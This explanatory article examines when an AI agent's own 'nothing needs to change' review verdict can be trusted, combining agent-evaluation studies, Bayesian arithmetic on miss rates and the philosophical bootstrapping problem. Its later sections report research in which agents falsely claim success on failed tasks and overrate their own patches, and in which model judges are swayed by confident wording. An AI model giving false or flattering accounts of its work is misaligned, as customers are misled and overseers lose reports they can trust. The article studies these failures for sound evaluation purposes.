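# Self-review and postmortems by AI agents: when to trust a system's verdict that nothing needs to change

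## What do self-review and postmortems do in an AI agent system?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. At each step it might query a database, run a program or send an email, then read the result and choose what to do next. In self-review, the system assesses its own work or methods, using either the same model or another part of the same pipeline. A postmortem is a written account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, how it was discovered and what will change.

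Agents now write postmortems about their own runs, as engineers have long done for computer systems, and the practice has moved from research code into products. Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that searches an agent's past sessions for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and edits the agent's memory. Customers choose whether the edits take effect automatically or wait for a person's approval.

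A self-review or postmortem ends either with a proposed change or with a no-change verdict, the conclusion that the process is sound and nothing needs to change. A proposed change is easier to evaluate because someone can try it and see whether results improve. A no-change verdict gives people nothing to try, and its wording is the same whether the process works or the reviewer had no way to detect what is wrong with it.

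### One refund, one night

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. This fictional example follows the outline of one in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems. The agent's task is to handle a request from a customer who says a $60 kettle arrived cracked and wants a refund. The agent looks up the refund policy, verifies the customer's identity, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The trajectory is the full record of these steps, including every tool call and its result. The outcome is the state of the shop's database at the end, specifically whether it contains the refund.

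The harness is the set of prompts, tools, parsers, filters and guardrails around the model that let it pay out money. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic points out, so a fault can be in either. In this example, the shop's fault is in the harness. The program that loads the refund policy cuts it off after the first page, so the model never receives the rule on page two that final-sale items get no refund.

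Each night, a fresh session of the same model receives the day's trajectories, the current memory file and an instruction to look for improvements. It can write a lesson into memory, such as "ask for the order number before looking up the account", edit the harness, for instance by adding a check in front of the refund tool, or change nothing. The agent starts work the next morning with the resulting memory and harness, and its new trajectories become the material for the next review. The final-sale refunds look correct to the reviewer in every trajectory because it gets the policy through the same loader as the agent and sees only the same single page.

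Research systems run a similar loop. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), a group of agents lives in a simulated world, and a "reflector" runs in two sessions at the end of each day. In the first session, it writes the day into a memory graph. Its prompt includes a warning that its context will be empty tomorrow and that only the graph carries over. In the second, it maintains the agent's skill library based on what the library did that day. The memory step compresses the day, so any symptom the reflector leaves out of the graph is unavailable to every later session, including later reviews, unless someone keeps the raw trajectories.

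Several designs allow a review to end without proposing a change. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), the lead agent enters a separate review session after finishing its work, and it may submit an empty proposal if the evidence doesn't justify a reusable revision. The session runs no new experiments, so an empty proposal rests entirely on existing records. The reflection prompt in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) includes an instruction to apply improvements "only if needed". In *Lessons from Luck*, an experiment on how chance outcomes get into stored lessons, Nakayashiki (2026) tried an instruction that included the sentence "If nothing about how the task should be done needs to change ..." This option is useful because a reviewer required to propose a change every time will do so even when none is needed. But it also lets a reviewer stop when it has merely failed to find a problem.

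### Where the practice comes from

The written postmortem came to software from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on the subject, defines a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the actions that resolved it, its root causes and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Teams agree in advance on what triggers one: downtime beyond some threshold, any data loss, an engineer having to step in, a slow resolution, or a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand.

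Google's postmortems are also blameless. The author names contributing causes without blaming anyone, and assumes that everybody acted in good faith on the information they had. Google traces this habit to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The practical reason for it is that people who fear punishment hide incidents. According to the chapter, "An unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed," so senior engineers examine the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough.

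Much of that safeguard can be lost when an agent writes the postmortem. A human postmortem starts from an incident that somebody has already noticed, whereas an agent's nightly review runs regardless and has to find any incident itself. In many agent designs, the second reader is the same model that wrote the postmortem. Follow-up work is also just as easy to neglect. Latent Operator's *Writing Postmortems for Your AI Agent*, a personal blog post and therefore only anecdotal evidence, describes an assistant whose 7 a.m. briefing missed overnight email because it looked back only one hour. The postmortem recommended looking back twelve hours, but nobody made the change, and the fault came back within days.

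*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the trajectory, and a self-reflection model that uses the trajectory and score to write a short text about what went wrong. That text is stored in a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The model's weights never change. The loop stops when the evaluator accepts a trajectory, which is in effect a verdict that nothing more needs to change.

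*Reflexion* worked well for its time. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it reached 91%, while GPT-4 alone scored 80%. In a more informative experiment, Shinn and colleagues removed one component at a time on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. With both self-written tests and reflection it solved 68%, with tests but no reflection 60%, and with reflection but no tests 52%. They explain that without tests the agent couldn't tell whether its code was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. These are GPT-4 results on a small sample, so they don't show how accurate current systems are. They do fit a finding by Huang and colleagues, cited in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), that self-correction without outside feedback can lower performance on reasoning tasks.

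*Reflexion* retries the same task, while *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons from one task to different ones, which is closer to what the refund agent needs. Before a task, the agent retrieves stored items that resemble it. Afterwards, a model judges whether the run succeeded, without access to the true answer, and extracts strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. Each item has a title, a one-line description and the lesson itself, and the system simply adds it to the bank.

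Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in this arrangement, matched the true labels only 72.7% of the time on a set of web-shopping tasks. The lessons still raised the same model's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% across the whole web-browsing benchmark. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality, accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results, and perfect labels gave the best. So a memory can be useful even when more than a quarter of the grades behind it are wrong. But this doesn't justify trusting any single grade, which is what accepting a no-change verdict requires.

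### Four claims that look alike

A morning report on the refund agent might include four claims that need quite different evidence: the kettle refund is done, it was safe, another refund failed because of a timeout, and the refund process is sound.

A verdict of "done" is the easiest to check, because someone can look at the result. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, compares the final database with the one correct end state and also checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The agent's own closing message is poor evidence by comparison. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. It found that false successes made up 44 to 52% of all failures in domains where only the agent controlled the system. Even a check of the end state can pass by accident.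 *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline conversation that passed only because the simulated customer ended it before the agent could make the booking it had just offered.

An agent can also send a refund to the right account while breaking a rule, such as by skipping the identity check, so "safe" needs its own test. Anthropic's refund example checks the database for a processed refund and separately checks the tool calls for an identity check and an amount of at most $100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes reaching the target state from obeying rules such as refund policies. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, also requires the agent to update the correct records without collateral side effects. These checks only catch violations of rules that someone has written into them. In the fictional shop, a final-sale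 refund of $60 to a verified customer passes both of Anthropic's tests because neither checks whether the sale was final.

"It failed because of a timeout" is a causal claim. It implies that the run would have succeeded without the timeout, and one trajectory rarely settles that. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, which describes a framework for systems that edit their own harness, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that a single failed run mixes one-off slips with structural faults, and that reflection on that run alone cannot separate them. Comparing many runs can help separate them. If a task passes under one version of the harness and fails under another, the difference between the versions may be the cause. If the tools work, the context stays intact and every retry still fails on the substance of the task, the model itself is the more likely limit, and they recommend that the diagnosis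 propose no harness edit. Without such comparisons, an agent can easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation. Latent Operator's assistant once blamed a broken briefing on a bug in message delivery when the model provider was having an outage.

The claim that "the process is sound" means that it has no faults that would affect any refund the shop will handle, including kinds that have not come up yet. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and a fault spoils one in 5,000 at random. About 82% of days will contain no example of the fault, and even a perfect reader of those days' trajectories would find nothing. One clean run is also weak evidence about the next. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The test may also share the fault, as the truncated policy does. For these reasons, no single test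 can settle whether the process is sound. Anthropic's guide recommends combining automated tests, monitoring of live use, user feedback and people reading transcripts, because no one layer catches every issue. A reviewer can honestly report only which layers ran and what each could have caught.

### Two errors, and how to count them

Set the actual state of the process against the verdict and there are four possible outcomes.

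| | Verdict: change something | Verdict: no change |
|---|---|---|
| Process faulty | The review reports a fault | Miss: the fault stays in place |
| Process sound | False alarm: a needless repair | Correct: the process stays as it is |

The top left cell includes reviews that correctly report trouble but then repair the wrong part. The two errors are the miss and the false alarm. In the refund shop, a missed fault recurs every day unnoticed. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary edit to a working system, which may do harm.

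Shinn and colleagues built a programming agent that wrote its own tests and submitted its code once they passed. They preferred false alarms, in which a test fails correct code, because the agent can still recognise the test as faulty and keep the code. If the tests pass incorrect code, the run ends with a bad answer. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong. On MBPP, another such set, 16.3% were wrong, and the full method scored slightly lower than GPT-4 alone, 77% against 80%.

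Six terms are enough to describe how good a reviewer is. The examples use a hypothetical night with 1,000 refunds, 50 of which the agent handled wrongly. The number 50 has to come from ground truth, which is what actually happened, established without relying on the system's own account.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often faults occur before anyone consults a review | 50 bad refunds in 1,000: 5% |
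| Miss rate | Share of real faults that the review fails to report | It reports 30 of the 50: 40% |
| False alarm rate | Share of sound cases in which the review reports a fault | It flags 95 of the 950 good refunds: 10% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | Of 200 verdicts at "90% sure", 180 are right: well calibrated |
| AUROC | Chance that a random good case scores above a random bad one | The good refund scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs: 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing |

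Of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's tests, 16.3% were wrong. This figure is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is the share of wrong programs that passed. Calculated from the published figures, and assuming they describe first attempts, the miss rate for the same tests is roughly two thirds.

A reviewer can also do well on calibration and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. One that attaches "95% sure this is fine" to every refund in the example is perfectly calibrated, because 95% of them are fine, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives good and bad refunds the same score. If it instead gave every good refund a 0.99 and every bad one a 0.98, its AUROC would be perfect, but it would be 98% confident that each bad refund was fine.

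All of these measures need many cases with known answers. For individual refunds, getting them is tedious but possible, because someone can pick a few hundred at random and check them by hand against the full policy. But there is only one refund process. If the same reviewer judges it sound thirty nights in a row, those verdicts don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows on how many of those nights the process had a fault.

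## How much does a "nothing needs to change" verdict prove?

If tests on processes with known faults have measured a reviewer's miss rate, a short calculation gives the chance that a fault remains after a no-change verdict.

If 1,000 agent processes like the refund shop's have a base rate of faults of 30%, 300 of them are faulty. A reviewer with a miss rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% would report 120 of those and pass the other 180. It would also wrongly flag 70 of the 700 sound processes and pass 630. So 810 processes would get a no-change verdict, and 180 of those, or 22%, would be faulty. The verdict therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to 22%, a reduction of only about a quarter.

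The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and a for the false alarm rate:

chance of a fault after a no-change verdict = (b × m) ÷ [(b × m) + (1 − b) × (1 − a)]

The numerator is the share of all processes that are faulty and pass. The denominator is the share that pass, faulty or not. In the example, the fraction is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.63), or about 0.22. The result would be different for other reviewers of the same 1,000 processes.

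| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| Strong | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Flags 40% of processes at random | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The reviewer that approves everything leaves the chance of a fault at 30% because it would have given the same verdict either way. The random reviewer also leaves it at 30%, although its many reports would make it look diligent. If a reviewer flagged half of the sound processes but only 40% of the faulty ones, its no-change verdict would be evidence of a fault and would raise the chance to 34%.

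The reviewer's contribution is easier to see in odds. A 30% chance that the process is faulty is odds of 3 to 7. A no-change verdict multiplies those odds by m ÷ (1 − a), the rate at which faulty processes pass divided by the rate at which sound ones pass. For the weak reviewer, the multiplier is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, so the odds fall to 2 to 7, which is 22% again. The strong reviewer's multiplier is about one eighteenth. If faulty and sound processes pass equally often, the multiplier is 1 and the verdict carries no information.

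The base rate matters just as much to the final figure. A no-change verdict from the weak reviewer lowers the chance of a fault only slightly, to 3.4%, where 5% of processes have one, and to 50% where 60% do. The reviewer's own reports can't supply the base rate, because they include its errors. In the example, it flags 190 of 1,000 processes, which suggests a base rate of 19% when the true figure is 30%. For a shop with a single refund process, the base rate is a judgement about how often comparable processes are faulty, and reasonable people could differ widely on it.

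### What a second verdict adds

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the 810 processes that passed. If its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, it passes 108 of the 180 faulty processes (60%) and 567 of the 630 sound ones (90%). The chance of a fault after two no-change verdicts is then 108 in 675, or 16%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 810 and the chance stays at 22%.

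Two reviewers are "independent" here if the second is no more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm about a sound process when the first has raised one. Reviewers who work in separate sessions, without seeing each other's notes, can still fail this condition because they share a model or a source of data.

Each verdict from a weak reviewer adds little evidence, even when the verdicts are independent. Seven verdicts from the weak reviewer lower the chance of a fault to 2.4%, about the same as one verdict from the strong reviewer.

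Most real pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere between independent and identical, and the refund shop shows why that can be nearly as bad as identical. Suppose a fault in the shop's process has a 60% chance of being one like the truncated policy, which no session using the same loader can detect. The reviewer passes a process with such a fault 90% of the time, just as it would a sound one. Suppose it misses only 15% of other faults. Its overall miss rate is still 60%, so one no-change verdict still leaves a 22% chance of a fault. A second leaves 21%. After thirty nights of no-change verdicts, with the process unchanged throughout, the chance is still about 20%, and more such verdicts will not lower it. Treating the thirty verdicts as independent would wrongly give a chance of about two in a million.

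### The gauge that certifies itself

All of these calculations use error rates established independently of the reviewer. Philosophers have long argued about cases where the only evidence for a source's reliability comes from the source itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

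In 2000, Jonathan Vogel gave the problem a sharper form with the story of Roxanne and her gas gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), sets out her reasoning step by step. The gauge is in fact reliable, but Roxanne has no reason to believe that it is and no reason to believe that it isn't. She looks at it every day and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (Her only ground for this is the gauge.)
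3. So today the reading matches the tank.
4. After many such days: the reading has matched the tank every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never checks the tank with a dipstick. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping, and most philosophers who have discussed it agree that she has learned nothing about her gauge. Her mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so on this theory she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is also justified in believing that the tank is full. She then needs only simple logic and an ordinary generalisation from many cases to conclude that her gauge is reliable, and if reliabilism is right, that conclusion is justified.

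Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even without the generalisation at the end, which looks like the weak point. Suppose Roxanne knows in advance that her gauge is either reliable or wrong every time. A single match would then rule out the second possibility, so she could conclude after one look that the gauge is reliable.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives another reason why it is too late to object at the end of Roxanne's reasoning. A gauge that picked at random among five possible readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne is entitled to believe that the gauge matched the tank ten times, she can hardly stay undecided about whether it is reliable. Barnett therefore rejects the earlier step, where she infers the contents of the tank from the reading. On his view, Roxanne needs some reason to think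 the gauge is reliable before she can believe anything based on its readings.

A single report still deserves some weight. Barnett argues that confidence in it should normally equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of the source's possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If a source of yes-or-no answers is equally likely to be always right or right half the time, its next answer deserves 75% confidence. Holding every answer at 75% produces no bootstrapping effect, however many answers come in. People gain unjustified confidence in the source when they treat each answer as more certain than that and then count the answers as successes.

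### Easy knowledge

In 2002, Stewart Cohen extended the problem beyond reliabilism under the name "easy knowledge". He argued that if a theory lets people gain knowledge from a source without knowing that the source is reliable, it makes it too easy for them to learn that their sources are reliable. In one of his examples, a father and son look at a table that appears red, and the son worries that it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers that the table is red, so it can't be white with red lights on it. His logic is valid, but he has done nothing to rule out the lights.

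A strict version of Cohen's principle runs into the ancient problem of the criterion, which threatens to show that nobody knows anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strict version requires people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. To find out whether it is reliable, they have to compare some of its results with the truth, using either the same source or another one. The other source needs checking too, and since nobody has infinitely many sources, they eventually have to rely on one they have already used.

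One might try to avoid this problem by saying that Roxanne knows the tank is full but can't know that the reading matches it. Melchior argues in a *Metaphilosophy* paper that this means giving up closure, the principle that people who know something also know whatever they can see follows from it. Most philosophers are reluctant to give it up.

Several philosophers have concluded that some self-trust is unavoidable. William Alston pointed out that nobody can check whether the senses are reliable without using them, but argued that this circularity doesn't by itself prevent the check from justifying its conclusion. If the senses are reliable, a record of their successes can support the belief that they are. He also saw that this achieves little, because if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its record can equally support the belief that it is. James Van Cleve defended accepting even bootstrapping,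 arguing that the alternative is scepticism. Crispin Wright held that people are entitled to rely on basic faculties such as perception without earning that right through evidence.

The dispute is still open. Cohen later proposed that a person could establish that perception is reliable by reasoning from experiences they only suppose they are having. Van Cleve replies that a rule for forming beliefs justifies a belief only when its condition is actually met, not when someone supposes that it is. He concludes that the bootstrapping problem "is still with us".

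Whatever the right answer is for perception, the defence of self-trust doesn't carry over easily to gauges. It depends on there being no alternative, since a person who distrusts all of their faculties at once has nothing left to check them with. Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick. Barnett similarly suggests that people may rely on their own faculties without prior evidence that those faculties are reliable, but not on instruments or other people's testimony. The nightly reviewer is an outside source for the owner of the refund shop, who can compare its verdicts with the full refund policy.

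### When a self-check counts as evidence

A more modest defence of self-trust is more convincing. Keith DeRose, whose argument Barnett discusses, defended Descartes against the charge of using reason to show that reason is reliable. DeRose replied that someone can discover that a faculty is unreliable by using it. Since the examination could have found a fault, finding none is some evidence that the faculty is reliable.

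Barnett illustrates how much such a verdict can prove with an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If he says he is a knight, she should raise her confidence that he is one from 50% to 67%, because a knight always says this and a fool says it half the time. This is the same calculation as for the reviewer, with a base rate of 50%, a miss rate of 50% and no false alarms.

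If the islander instead vouches for a second islander, who is also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, Carol should be 75% confident that the second one is a knight. The islander's word is weaker evidence when he vouches for himself, even though he is no more likely to be wrong about himself than about anyone else. This is because a fool who is wrong about himself is always calling a fool a knight, whereas his mistakes about others also include calling a knight a fool.

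The benefit disappears if the source might be systematically wrong. If the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, a knave will claim to be a knight too. If the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, then after hearing the claim Carol should think there is a 40% chance that he is a knight and a 40% chance that he is a knave, up from a third each. His expected reliability is 50%, the same as before he spoke. Barnett makes this point against DeRose because Descartes worried that a demon had made his reason go wrong systematically, and reason corrupted in that way would also judge itself reliable.

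Roxanne's procedure doesn't offer even Carol's modest gain, because it can't produce an unfavourable result. Whatever the gauge reads, she will conclude that it matches the tank. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts with no justification for a claim, but she knows that the investigation will justify accepting it if it is true and won't justify rejecting it. He argues that a correct theory of justification can't allow this, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. After hearing the stories, the king still doesn't know whether the jester is a ladies' man, even if they are all true.

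Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because a person's way of knowing that they are conscious can't return the answer "no" either, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that nobody ever investigates whether they are conscious without already having justification for the answer, so the case isn't a no-lose investigation. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and a review of a refund process is plainly like Roxanne's case, because nobody starts out with the answer.

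In Bayesian terms, a guaranteed pass multiplies the odds that a process is sound by 1, because faulty and sound processes pass equally often. A self-check supports a claim of soundness only if it is more likely to flag a faulty process than a sound one. Being able to return either verdict isn't enough. A reviewer that flags 40% of processes at random can do that, but its approval is no evidence of soundness, because it passes faulty and sound processes at the same rate.

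Self-checks can detect faults that produce contradictions. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and accepting whatever colour each appears to be. He grants that the colours might have seemed unstable, and that he gains some evidence that his vision works when they don't. He doesn't think this evidence is enough to conclude that his vision is reliable, because the test would go just as smoothly if red things always looked green to him.

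The shop's reviewer is in the same position. The loader always cuts the refund policy after page one, so the records agree with one another. If it cut the policy at a different place each night, the reviewer could notice rules appearing and vanishing between trajectories. The agent could still catch this consistent fault itself by comparing the number of pages in the stored policy file (two) with the number that reached the model (one), provided it gets the first number without going through the loader.

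## How accurately do agents judge whether their own work succeeded?

Most measurements in this section test how well agents judge a single task, because single tasks are easier to check than whole processes. Judging a single task should also be easier for agents, yet they often get it wrong.

### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct test. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that need an average of 107 changed lines across about four files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It saw different material each time: first only the task description and existing code, then the trajectory so far, and finally the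 finished patch (the changes to the code). It could read files but not run anything, so these results are about review by reading.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

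The models' estimates of success after the work were two to three and a half times the true success rates. AUROC, which measures how well these estimates separate successes from failures, matters more to anyone who wants to use the verdicts, and it was close to chance for all three models. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

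Surprisingly, seeing the patch didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer focuses on how plausible the patch looks and stops thinking about what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the biggest risk was getting the exact name of an internal setting right without a reference. After reading the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% and noted that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Rereading a tidy patch doesn't reveal the right name if the one it uses is wrong.

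That explanation is plausible but unproven. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty ranges are wide, at 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three models made better estimates before the work than after it, but none of the individual differences is statistically significant. It is safer to conclude only that having the finished patch did not visibly improve the estimates.

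Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The estimates fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop gave little indication of which runs would fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut had already found a similar weakness, using a different design, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially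 less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

More work can make an agent's predictions worse, as it did for the Sonnet models. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which made their estimates more informative. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail too, and the gap between the two groups shrank. Several of the models regained some of that gap when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted, so a separate review at the end can help. Claude's estimates rose during the work in this experiment but fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues, who told their reviewer to look for signs of confusion. That instruction may not fully explain the difference,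 because the models and tasks also differed. Still, it would be unwise to treat a falling estimate as a warning without testing it first.

Advance predictions on short tasks were better. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

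Experience of failure helped some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do half of them. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and it saw the results of the jobs it had accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs and began to make money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's profit came mostly from accepting fewer jobs, because it became no better at picking the ones it could do. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those predictions, so they earned less because their predictions were too optimistic.

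An AUROC above 0.5 can also overstate how well an agent judges its own work. If the agent knows that long tasks are harder than short ones and scores them accordingly, its scores will separate successes from failures across a mixed set of tasks, even if it can't tell which of ten attempts at the same task failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the run has gone. For the refund shop, knowing that disputed refunds are difficult would help decide which ones a person should handle, but it wouldn't identify the refunds the agent got wrong last night.

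### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to find problems in the finished patch, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating its chance of success. The ordinary instruction asked whether the patch was correct. In one task, the agent had to make a library website return a new kind of book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The patch failed, and the bug-hunting reviewer had given it only 25% after following the data further and finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

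The average estimates fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, all still far too high. The share of failed tasks that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. A company that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would have missed a much smaller share of the failures.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones. Because the two drops were nearly equal, the order of the scores barely changed, and the reviewer got no better at telling good patches from bad. Its AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two, slipped from 0.58 to 0.55. The scores became more accurate on average only because they had been too high already. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated scores by keeping the ordinary review and rescaling its scores to fit known outcomes. This cut GPT's calibration error,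 the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Anyone with a set of checked cases can make this correction without a second review, but it doesn't reveal which patches are bad.

With a bug-finding prompt, Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. This is consistent with a real improvement, but with so few tasks it could be chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). Looking for bugs also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. I would still use the prompt for Claude, where the possible gain is largest, but a bug-finding prompt needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

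The reviewers' bias towards patches from their own model can't explain the overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both more generous to GPT's patches, and both overrated both sets of patches. The problem also appears outside SWE-bench. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks it covered, under each of three ways of asking. Asking for more detail about uncertainty also slightly lowered average task success across five models, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

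### When the agent says the job is done

Agents in ordinary use rarely give a probability that they succeeded; they tell the customer, for example, that the refund has gone through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, published in June 2026, counted how often such messages were false in 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents failed 1,730 times. A program sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases that claim success or admit failure. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

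The agents claimed success in 45% of their airline failures and 47% of their retail failures. (The slightly different range quoted earlier comes from the study's summary.) The rate varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, but it argued that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

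These percentages cover only failed runs, but a shop owner usually wants to know how likely a claim of success is to be false. The airline agents failed in 22% of all runs. If every successful run ended in a claim of success, about 11% of the claims were false, leaving aside the ambiguous messages. A run that ended in such a claim was therefore about half as likely to have failed as the average run. That makes the claims useful, but an 11% error rate would still leave many customers wrongly believing they have a refund.

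Some agents report success whether or not they succeed, so their reports can't be used to tell which attempts failed. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), models from 2025 controlled a simulated household robot. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 tried 306 times to swap a mug and a cube. It reported success every time but succeeded only about three quarters of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 made no false claims, but it also never failed, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have noticed a failure.

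In the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. The simulated customer in those tasks could also check the state of the system, and it may well be that a second party with access makes agents report their results more honestly. This result can't prove that, because it comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways that could affect what an agent says when it fails. A test would need to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

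The same study includes a second set of tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps. Agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of the failures in which they reported any result. That figure leaves out two of the four agent designs, which always reported success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are now very old. The result supports the claim that the problem isn't limited to customer service, but the percentage shouldn't be used to estimate the rate for current agents.

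### Judges and word counts

A common safeguard is to have another language model read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five different instructions. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when it wasn't shown the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen, didn't help.

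Confident language seems to have raised the judges' ratings. Three of them rated trajectories that used the vocabulary of success as more likely to be complete than trajectories that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. Such a judge would therefore rate a failed run lower if the agent admitted the failure than if it claimed success.

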